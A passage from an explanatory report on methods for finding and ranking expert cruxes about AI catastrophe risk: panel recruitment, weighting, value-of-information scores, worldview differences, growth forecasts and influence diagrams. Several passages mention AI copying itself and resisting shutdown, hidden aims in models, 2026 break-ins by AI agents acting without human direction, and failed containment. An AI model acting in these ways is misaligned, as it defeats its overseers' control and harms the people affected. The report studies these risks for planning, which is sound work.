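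The 2023 study mostly followed Alexander's approach. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded it, recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group. These experts could argue their case well, but people recruited through one network have often read the same essays and worry about the same things. The organisers chose the skeptics partly for the quality of their written reasoning.

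Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, and the skeptics' best crux was whether superforecasters would change their minds. If the organisers had recruited machine learning professors who doubt the risk, the best crux might well have been whether other professors would change their minds. The organisers also chose the even split between the camps, so it isn't evidence of how common either view is among experts.

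*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which began in 2025, sought the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. Its 339 experts are 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The organisers drew up lists from sources such as citation counts, top-rated conference papers, contributors to leading AI models and the staff of policy institutes. They also let invited experts recommend others, which added 172 names.

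Even with a careful invitation list, the people who accept can differ from those who don't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of the original list. Staff of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of the list. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups, and the main results hardly changed.

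That is reassuring about the panel's average forecasts, but weighting can't add a crux that nobody proposed. If the lab staff who declined would have raised a problem that only insiders know about, giving the other lab staff double weight won't add it to the list.

Other surveys have the same difficulty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected ratings from 272 experts, warns that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, tries to limit the problem by separating people in academia, industry and AI safety so that no one group dominates the total. But the academic results still leave out any academics who ignored the invitation because they found the topic silly.

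A mix of professions doesn't guarantee a mix of opinions. On the 2025 panel, the average forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers seldom differed significantly, although individuals disagreed widely. A planner who recruits ten people from each profession could still end up with very few on one side of a disagreement.

### How much of the variation is between people

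For many questions, the panel's experts gave a range as well as a central forecast. The researchers used these ranges to estimate a probability distribution for each expert, combined the distributions, and split the total variance into two parts:

**total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' mean forecasts**

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, and each has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each expert's variance is 100. Their means are both 10 points from the midpoint, so the variance between them is also 100. Half of the total variance comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them.

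The panel's real answers gave almost the same split, with uncertainty within individuals making up 49% of the variation and disagreement between individuals making up 51%, across all the questions that allowed a range. Planners therefore have good reason to calculate both VOI and VOD, because interviewing one expert, however thoroughly, misses about half of the variation, and looking only at where experts disagree misses the other half.

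The share due to disagreement can grow as forecasts look further ahead. For work hours assisted by AI, it rose from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030, while the total standard deviation rose from 5.7 to 22 percentage points. These figures imply that the experts' individual mean forecasts for 2030 had a standard deviation of about 15 points. The average of 11 randomly chosen experts would typically differ from the whole group's average by about 4.5 points, a large error given a median forecast of 18%. With 339 experts, the error would be less than one point, but only if they were chosen at random.

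The split also depends on who is on the panel. Adding a few people with extreme views would raise the share due to disagreement, even if nobody else changed an answer. The questions covered topics like electricity use and test scores, so the split may be quite different for questions about the risk of catastrophe.

### Changing the mix without changing any answers

The POM scores from the 2023 study show how a ranking can depend on the number of people in each group. The table combines the two groups' median scores on five of the questions due to resolve by 2030, weighting each group's score by its share of an imaginary panel. If the concerned group makes up 80% of the panel, for example, the score for self-copying AI is 0.8 × 1.35 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 1.26.

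| Crux | Concerned POM (%) | Skeptic POM (%) | 80% concerned | 50% concerned | 20% concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers change their minds | 2.43 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 1.22 | 0.49 |
| Major powers go to war | 2.04 | 0.00 | 1.63 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| Evidence of misalignment appears | 1.74 | 0.05 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
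| Superforecasters change their minds | 0.43 | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.01 |

On the mostly concerned panel, the top three questions are about alignment researchers, war and evidence of misalignment. On the mostly skeptical panel, they are about superforecasters, self-copying AI and alignment researchers. The panels share only the question about alignment researchers, even though each participant's answers are the same in both cases. If nobody had proposed the misalignment question, self-copying AI would have come third on the mostly concerned panel, and the panels would have shared two of their top three. The ranking therefore depends on both who scores the questions and who suggests them.

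The top-ranked crux changes at fairly ordinary proportions of concerned panelists. The crux about alignment researchers ranks first if more than about 45% of the panel is concerned, the one about superforecasters if less than about 21% is, and the one about self-copying AI in between. A planner could change which crux ranks first by recruiting a few more people from either camp.

Averaging medians ignores the spread of scores inside each camp, and a few very high scores could make the true average of a mixed panel quite different. A planner who wants to use these results should recalculate each ranking from the published individual answers.

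Using VOI instead of POM would hide the problem, because people with very low estimates of the risk can only have very low VOI. With median VOI scores in the same calculation, alignment researchers stay in first place until the concerned group makes up less than 3% of the panel, but the ranking looks stable only because the skeptics have almost no influence on it.

### Should accurate forecasters count for more?

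A planner could give more weight to people with better forecasting records, which the tournament has begun to provide. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

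Despite that equality, the two groups differed widely on AI. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For one of these outcomes, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, experts gave 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups expected too much progress on green technology, and the experts were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with $4.50 from the superforecasters and an actual price of $7.50. In these cases the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology.

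The AI questions seem the most relevant to AI scenarios, but four questions are not much evidence. Experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent, but all four reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so the evidence may be closer in strength to that from a single question.

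A later comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), points to a similar conclusion. It compares forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

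Todd chose the comparisons and was scoring some personal forecasts along with everyone else's, so this is a less systematic test than the tournament. The experts also made some very large errors. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Some forecasts overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters expected scores of around 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, when the best result was closer to 80%. Todd acknowledges that most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

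None of this shows who is right about catastrophe. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. A reply under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* points out that the participants with the best "reciprocal scores" gave the lowest probabilities of AI risk, which favours the skeptics. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, which is useful when the real answer is decades away. But people can predict others' opinions well even when those opinions are wrong.

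Weighting panelists by accuracy can also change the ranking in the same way as recruiting more people from one camp. Suppose half of a panel are concerned experts and half are skeptical superforecasters, and the planner gives the experts 2.5 times the weight because they have a better record on AI. The averages then match those of a panel that is 71% concerned, and self-copying AI falls from second place to fourth.

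A reasonable compromise is to give more weight to experts who have forecast AI accurately, but only when estimating the likelihood of a crux that resolves within a few years. VOI also depends on how much such events change the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and no one has a record of judging that. A poor record isn't a good reason to exclude someone's cruxes from the list, because a bad forecaster may still notice something the others missed.

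Combining people's forecasts probably matters more than finding the best forecasters. Taking the median of the tournament participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups.

Group differences can also shrink quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the same panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 once in the summer of 2025 and again the following spring. On a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century", the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between them by about half. A planner should therefore sort people into camps by their current views, not by their profession or their answers in an earlier study.

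### People the panels leave out

Two-thirds of the respondents in the 2025 panel's first survey lived in North America, and the policy institutes with the most members on the panel are nearly all American or British. None of the panel's four categories covers workers whose jobs AI may change or serving security officials. The 1,400 members of the public who answer the same surveys include many workers, but they all live in the United States and the organisers did not choose them for their experience of AI at work.

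Different groups of experts might propose cruxes that the others would miss. Chinese researchers may know whether Chinese labs would slow down if American ones did. Call centre workers or translators could describe which tasks their employers hand to AI and which they quietly take back. Security officials might ask whether a government would seize control of a lab, or whether a rival would sabotage one.

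None of the three exercises compared lists made with and without these groups, so we can't tell from them how much the cruxes would change. But the concerned group and the skeptics had very different top cruxes, which shows that adding a different camp can change the list a great deal. Guessing what an absent group would choose is also risky, as McCaslin and colleagues found with their stand-ins for the concerned experts.

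A planner who can't recruit a full panel from a missing group can still interview three or four of its members and add their suggestions to the list before anyone scores it. If some of these score well even with the existing panel, the panel has probably missed others, and a larger round of interviews would be worthwhile. Retired officials may be easier to interview than serving ones, though their knowledge will be less current.

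### Testing whether the list depends on the panel

The simplest precaution is to publish each camp's scores in a separate column, with the number of people in the camp. Readers can then apply their own weights, as in the table above. The planner should define the camps before seeing the scores, and may need more than two. Someone who doubts the risk because they expect slow AI progress has different cruxes from someone who expects rapid progress but thinks killing everyone is too hard.

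Next, the planner can drop one camp at a time and see how the top cruxes change. Without the skeptics, the top three 2030 cruxes by POM in the 2023 study concern alignment researchers, war and evidence of misalignment. Without the concerned group, the top three concern superforecasters, self-copying AI and lethal technology. The two lists don't overlap, so a planner who published either one as "the experts' cruxes" would be describing only one camp.

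The same test works for recruitment channels. If removing everyone the funder recommended changes the top of the list, the planner should find more people through other channels before relying on the list. With a small panel, removing one person at a time can also show whether a single unusual answer has pushed a crux to the top.

Averaging tends to push down cruxes that matter only to a minority, so they need separate treatment. The planner can give each camp the same number of places on the shortlist, such as three, whatever the camp's size, and then ask the people who proposed a minority crux to explain it. Their explanation should reveal whether they know something the others don't or have read the question differently. If the explanation holds up and the answer to the crux would change one of the decisions on the planner's list, the crux should stay, even if only two people care about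 it.

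## Near-term observable cruxes and long-run differences in worldview

Most of the cruxes in the 2023 study are events anyone will be able to check by 2030. Their near dates make them easier to score, but they explain little of the disagreement about AI risk by 2100. Planners who build scenarios only from such events could leave out most of what the experts disagree about.

### How far one answer narrows the gap

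One of the study's best convergent cruxes was the question about self-copying AI. Rosenberg and colleagues work through it for the median pair, a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, estimate today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
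| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |

The combined probability of a yes is 22.2%. Rosenberg and colleagues expect a gap of 21.48 points after the answer, about 5% less than today. The 5% comes from VOD, which measures disagreement with logarithms. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7, so the pair would move about one percentage point closer on average.

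Only a no would narrow the gap between Blake and Yael. A yes would widen it, because it would alarm Yael far more than Blake. Yael would not expect the gap to narrow on average, since nobody can expect their own estimate to fall and Blake's hardly moves. The average gap after the answer is still 22.7 points using Yael's 31.5% probability of a yes, and 20.9 points using Blake's 15%.

Bad news tends to widen a gap like this even when both people agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose two people start from the groups' final medians, 0.12% and 20%. Each person multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence:

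| Likelihood ratio | Skeptic | Concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (reassuring) | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |

The two people's odds differ by a factor of about 208 in every row. Only extremely strong evidence would seriously worry both of them, and few events before 2030 are likely to provide it.

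Besides the skeptics' very low estimates and differing readings of the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues give two explanations for the small effect. Because 2030 is seventy years before 2100, early events may reveal little about the rest of the century. Participants may also have failed to find better questions.

Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that no single question could remove much of a large disagreement, since people who had such a question would already disagree less. That isn't strictly true, because Ben and Clara, in the earlier example, disagreed almost entirely about whether one event would happen. But for the median pairs in the study, a single question accounted for far less of the disagreement.

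Answering several questions could reduce disagreement more than answering one. If ten unrelated questions each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, about 40% of the initial disagreement would disappear. The real questions overlap, so the total reduction would probably be smaller.

### What did separate the groups

The two groups largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median member of the concerned group gave 88%.

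The two groups disagreed about what would happen next, so the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in events was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some skeptics argued that AI might run out of useful training data. The skeptics also gave a median chance of 20.4%, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, for example because of its cost or a collective decision.

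The groups' forecasts of harm also differed mainly in timing. The question covered extinction, a halving of the population and a large fall in human well-being:

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned group | Skeptic group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row gives totals of 40% and 30% over a thousand years. Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%. The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, so their 30% total is only a rough guide.

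The groups' totals were similar, but the risks behind them differed. The concerned group put the chance of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the skeptics put it at 0.02%. The skeptics thought it more likely that people would misuse AI in a way that greatly reduced well-being, giving this a 4% chance compared with the concerned group's 2%. A planner could reasonably conclude that both groups see serious long-term danger but disagree about the risk of extinction.

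### Two ways of reasoning about the future

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the dispute to beliefs that go beyond AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that human extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong. The concerned group tended to think that survival would require a long series of things to go right. They pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often led to the extinction of other species, such as large mammals on most continents.

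Both arguments multiply probabilities, but one takes survival as the default outcome and the other takes extinction. Suppose extinction needs four failures, each 30% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The risk is 0.3⁴ = 0.8%. Now suppose survival needs four successes, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of survival is 0.8⁴ = 41%, which leaves a 59% risk of extinction. None of the individual probabilities looks extreme, so most of the difference comes from the choice of default.

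The groups also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. One crux was whether developers would make a capable language model that never describes violence, and use both testing and "robust theoretical reasoning" to show that it never would. If this happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimated probability of catastrophe to 8%, partly because the theory would mean people understood these models much better. The median skeptic would stay at 0.1%.

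Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether this is really a difference in worldview. One commenter noted that nobody has ever built an AI that outperforms humans at everything, or a technology that could kill everyone. Skeptics can therefore appeal to history, while people who expect a break with history have to explain why. On this view, the concerned group relies on multi-step arguments because of the position it is defending, not because it generally prefers them.

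Another reader accepted this explanation but replied that it does not make the arguments more reliable. The reader argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that these had failed to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records. That point was stronger in 2024 than it is now, given how far superforecasters have underestimated AI progress.

A further comment suggests settling the matter by checking whether the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects. Researchers could give both groups a topic on which the skeptics are the ones who expect a break with precedent. If the groups swapped styles of argument, the difference would come from their positions on AI. Rosenberg and colleagues list a similar comparison with other debates as future work.

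Ajeya Cotra is very worried about AI but defends some of the skeptics' caution. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court that excludes evidence an individual might reasonably use. This makes science slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, probably about 80 years before scientists reached a consensus. In return, science can establish facts so firmly that people accept them whatever they believed before, as in the bottom row of the likelihood table.

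Research on AI has trouble keeping up with the technology. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in a randomised trial that early-2025 AI tools seemed to slow software developers down. When it tried to study late-2025 tools, developers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI. Cotra still thinks scientists could agree on enough facts to justify serious technical standards in time, partly because faster AI progress also gives them more to test.

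### What has happened to the 2023 cruxes

The 2023 questions give an early test of whether observable events bring people's views closer together. One asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes two such results: a computer-checked solution to one Millennium Prize Problem, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic found while working with the company's model Claude. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Millennium Prize Problem and one of Hilbert's problems.

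The wording therefore suggests that the answer is yes. Formally, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy decides, and it has to judge whether the key pieces of a solution came from prompting an AI system. The skeptics, who were mostly superforecasters, had given this event a median probability of 20% and the concerned group 10%, so the skeptics had the better forecast this time.

Neither group expected the answer to matter much. The median concerned participant expected to put the probability of catastrophe at 20% after a yes and 23.75% after a no. For the skeptics, the figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. Only a new survey of the same 22 people could show whether they have changed their forecasts as little as they predicted. Williams is one example of someone who accepts the mathematical results and remains skeptical, agreeing that AI is heading in the direction its most excited observers describe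 but disputing how fast and how far it will go.

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are relevant to the crux about self-copying AI, but they do not settle it. The crux resolves as yes only if METR or a similar project concludes that the best models can make workable plans to copy themselves, can acquire resources, and can resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The evidence must come from real conditions or close simulations. A break-in might count as acquiring resources if the agents gained computing power or money, but it does not show that they could copy themselves or resist a shutdown.

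Break-ins are closer to a different question, on whether developers will try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems because it sought power. Hacking without human direction counts as seeking power, but the system must also have cost at least $10 million to develop. Patching the system or tightening its permissions would probably not count as trying to disable it. A planner who recorded either question as answered because of a break-in would be substituting an easier question for the participants' question.

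Other forecasters have changed their views in the meantime. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040. Superforecasters raised their ratings most, experts about half as much, and the public hardly at all. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their ratings by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

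The repeated question avoids a problem raised in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, which is that an average can change just because different people answered. That page instead tracks named forecasters. It shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures project moved their dates for human-level AI later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Progress on AI can evidently move informed people's forecasts in both directions within two years.

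Experts and superforecasters now agree closely on when AI will match skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. Both groups give an 80% chance that most panelists will say this has happened before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. But the 2023 groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely this century, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 100. The survey closed in May, months before the mathematical results in Williams's essay, so it can't measure their effect.

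### Economists and technologists

A similar dispute about economic growth has continued through years of rapid AI progress. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. People who work in AI mostly give the high figures, and economists mostly give the low ones.

Many of these economists do not doubt AI's capabilities. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think the explosion in those capabilities has already begun and will continue. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones similarly expects AI to be the most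 transformative technology of the modern era but to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the split largely to "weak links", the steps in production that hold back all the others. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work and AI eliminates 80 of them. Output per hour rises fivefold. If AI then becomes a thousand times better at the same steps, output per hour rises no further, because people still have to do the other 20 hours.

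The same fivefold rise can support either side's forecast, depending on how long it takes to spread through the economy. It adds about 5.5% a year if that takes 30 years, and about 38% a year if it takes five. The two camps could agree completely about what AI can do and still disagree widely about how long firms take to reorganise around it.

Demand may also limit growth. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) objects that nearly all economic studies of AI examine how much more people could produce, and few examine what people would want to buy. It gives the example of Anthropic's scenarios in which the US economy grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. Anthropic derived these from AI's effects on jobs, so all three could leave out a future in which production becomes cheap but people do not want much more of what AI makes.

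Commentators explain this dispute differently. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two camps remain far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that the cause may be their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. AI Frontiers traces the range of forecasts to three specific assumptions, each of which implies predictions that people can already test. Both explanations could be right if starting from two centuries of fairly steady growth makes economists more willing to assume that bottlenecks will persist.

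More tests of AI's abilities are unlikely to resolve this. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) found that people disagree about what measurements of AI's research skills imply, even as the measurements improve. Its pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to follow if AI reached various levels of skill. This format is useful for planners because it separates disagreement about AI's abilities from disagreement about their effects.

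The 2023 participants disagreed about whether rapid growth would come and what it would imply about the risk of catastrophe. Members of the concerned group gave probabilities from 15% to 75% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, while skeptics gave probabilities from 0.1% to 11.2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. A growth axis would therefore reflect a real dispute about the economy, but a planner could not assume that the high-growth end was also the dangerous one.

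### Signposts, axes and how to tell them apart

Observable cruxes usually work better as signposts than as axes, because each concerns a single event whose outcome may be known before the plan takes effect. A lasting difference in worldview can become an axis only if planners can restate it as a fact about the world. For example, a writer could not set a scenario in "a world where theoretical arguments are reliable", because they would not know what happens there.

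The main differences between the camps pass this test after some rewording:

| Difference in worldview | The same difference as a fact about the world | A possible signpost |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes slowly, or AI will break with precedent | Do firms take years or decades to reorganise around a new AI ability? | Hospitals or builders change how they work within three years of a new tool |
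| Only demonstrations count, or theory can warn us first | Does dangerous behaviour appear in weaker systems before stronger ones can do serious harm? | Evaluators find a behaviour before it causes damage outside a test |
| Disaster needs many failures, or safety needs many successes | Can one uncontrolled AI system cause a catastrophe, or would other safeguards stop it? | Real incidents spread widely, or people contain them quickly |
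| Growth follows ability, or bottlenecks hold it back | Do tasks that AI cannot do keep growth below about 5%? | National growth stays above 5% for several years |

The second row is close to question B in the licensing example, and the agency's choice depended on that question. A dispute about how to reason can therefore be highly relevant to a decision once someone rewords it. If none of the planner's options depends on the reworded question, it should not become an axis, however deep the dispute behind it.

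The mathematics question shows why the rule treats observable events as signposts. In 2023, it could have supported an axis running from "AI solves a famous problem" to "it doesn't." By the end of 2026, more than three years before the question's deadline, half the scenarios built on that axis would have been out of date. The same event would still have been useful as a signpost for fast progress in AI's reasoning.

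But the rule has exceptions. A war between major powers is easy to observe and could happen before 2030, yet it would change trade, chip supplies and cooperation on safety at once. It could make a good axis if the plan has to work both with and without a war. The date when AI displaces humans, by contrast, is a fact about the world, but a planner deciding what to do in 2027 can't use the difference between 2045 and 2450 until someone works out what each date would mean for the next few years.

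Evidence will not settle some disagreements. Several skeptics agreed that a small chance of an extreme disaster justifies precaution, but how much precaution is partly a question of values. Two officials who disagree about this can still use the same scenarios. They would disagree only about how likely each scenario is or how bad a result they are willing to risk, and the planner can show how each candidate policy fares under both views.

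## Mapping dependence between disagreements: influence diagrams and the MTAIR project

A ranked list shows how informative each crux is on its own, but not how much the answer to a second would add once the first is known. Two cruxes near the top may be almost the same question, and a planner who picks both would then have two nearly identical axes. The 2023 study can't reveal such overlaps because it collected no forecasts for combinations of events. The superforecasters in the conditional trees project worked through all 16 combinations of four questions, but ten questions would have 1,024.

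A list also omits the reasoning that connects its items. A co-founder of an AI forecasting company complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the report on the 2023 study listed cruxes and measured their importance, but that readers could not use them to update their own models of the world. A search of its 150 pages for existing quantitative models of AI risk found only two references, both to a podcast appearance. The critic expected that the two groups would have converged more if they had worked from such models. This is only a guess, but a model would at least let readers change one assumption and see what follows.

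### How to read an influence diagram

An influence diagram is a graph whose nodes are uncertainties, decisions and outcomes, and whose arrows show what bears on what. If all the nodes are uncertainties, and each has a table of probabilities, the graph is a Bayesian network.

Takeoff, the step from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, makes a good example. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, some researchers expect takeoff to last years. Others think that AI able to automate much of AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks. Whether AI automates this research therefore bears on how fast takeoff will be. Adding the chance that developers can detect hidden aims in their models, and the ultimate question of catastrophe, gives four nodes:

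**Automation → Fast takeoff → Catastrophe ← Detection**

The probabilities below are invented, and belong to one imaginary person.

| Node | If | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | | 50% |
| Fast takeoff | AI automates research | 90% |
| Fast takeoff | It does not | 10% |
| Detection | | 50% |
| Catastrophe | Takeoff is fast and detection works | 15% |
| Catastrophe | Takeoff is fast and detection fails | 35% |
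| Catastrophe | Takeoff is gradual and detection works | 2% |
| Catastrophe | Takeoff is gradual and detection fails | 8% |

An arrow from one question to another means that the answer to the first affects the probability of the second, whether or not the first event causes the second. The arrows can't form a loop. Because there is no arrow from automation to catastrophe, once this person knows how fast takeoff is, learning whether AI automated research would not change their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

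To get the probability of any combination, multiply one entry from each table:

**P(A, F, D, C) = P(A) × P(F|A) × P(D) × P(C|F, D)**

The letters stand for the four nodes in the order of the table. The chance that AI automates research, takeoff is fast, detection fails and a catastrophe follows is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.35 = 7.9%. Adding up all the combinations that include a catastrophe gives an overall risk of 15%. Learning about a later node also changes the probability of an earlier one. If this person learns that takeoff is fast, their probability that AI has automated research rises from 50% to 90%.

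The missing arrows reduce the number of probabilities to estimate. A full description of four yes-or-no questions needs 15, but this network needs eight. For ten questions, a full description would need 1,023, while a network would need at most 40 if no node has more than two arrows pointing to it.

### Building one

1. Put the ultimate question at the end and ask the expert what bears on it directly. Repeat this for each answer until further questions would add little.
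2. Test the missing arrows. "If you already knew how fast takeoff was, would you still care whether AI had automated research?" If the expert says yes, add an arrow from automation to catastrophe.
3. Look for shared causes. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on modelling AI risk, gives the example of a research culture that influences both AI progress and spending on safety. Without a node for the culture, the two could look independent.
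4. Fill in the tables, calculate the overall risk and compare it with the expert's direct estimate. If they differ, the expert should revise one or the other.
5. Add the decisions, and the outcome that the planner cares about.

Suppose a licensing rule would raise the chance that detection works from 50% to 70%. With an arrow from the rule to detection, the diagram shows that the rule would cut the overall risk from 15% to 12.4%. The reduction is 4 percentage points if takeoff is fast and 1.2 if it is gradual. An agency that wants the rule only if it cuts the risk by at least 2 points would adopt it now, but would drop it on learning that takeoff will be gradual. Takeoff speed therefore matters to this decision, although it made no difference to the choice between licensing and waiting in the earlier example.

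### How two cruxes can overlap

The same network gives the VOI of each crux and each pair of cruxes, using base-10 logarithms as before:

| What the person learns | Estimate of catastrophe afterwards | VOI | Percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | 5% or 25% | 0.0184 | 10.0% |
| Automation | 7% or 23% | 0.0114 | 6.2% |
| Detection | 8.5% or 21.5% | 0.0074 | 4.0% |
| Takeoff speed and automation | 5% or 25% | 0.0184 | 10.0% |
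| Automation and detection | From 3.3% to 32.3% | 0.0192 | 10.5% |
| Takeoff speed and detection | From 2% to 35% | 0.0265 | 14.4% |

Takeoff speed and automation are the top two cruxes. Their VOI scores add up to 0.0298, but their joint VOI is only 0.0184, because once this person knows the takeoff speed, learning about automation would not change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The second and third cruxes have a higher joint VOI than the first and second. If planners used the top two as the axes of a two-by-two matrix, two of its corners would have only a 5% chance each.

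The overlap depends on whose beliefs the network describes. Someone who expects gradual takeoff might put the chance of a fast takeoff at 20% even if AI automates research, and agree with every other entry. Their overall risk estimate would be 8%, and learning whether AI will automate research would move it only to 7% or 9%. Automation would hardly be a crux for them, with a VOI of 0.0003.

A planner who has no time to build a diagram can check a pair of cruxes by asking experts how likely each of the four combinations of answers is, and how likely catastrophe is under each one. This adds little to a survey.

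### From fault trees to a hypothesis map

Risk analysts used diagrams like these for nuclear power plants long before anyone applied them to AI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) combines influence diagrams with fault trees. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works down through the events that could combine to produce it. Every event below an AND gate must happen, while one is enough below an OR gate.

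At the top of their tree is a catastrophe caused by AI much more intelligent than humans. It requires six conditions:

- Such AI is possible.
- People build an AI that can keep improving itself.
- Efforts to contain it fail.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nobody can deter it.

Barrett and Baum then added decisions, such as review boards for risky research and funding for safety work, with arrows from each decision to the events it might prevent.

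Barrett and Baum did not know how all the branches combined. Developers might build four kinds of safety measure into an AI before takeoff, and it might be that any one is enough or that all four are necessary. Barrett and Baum marked the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. The choice between AND and OR can matter more than any of the numbers. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is 6% when one success is enough and 94% when all four must succeed.

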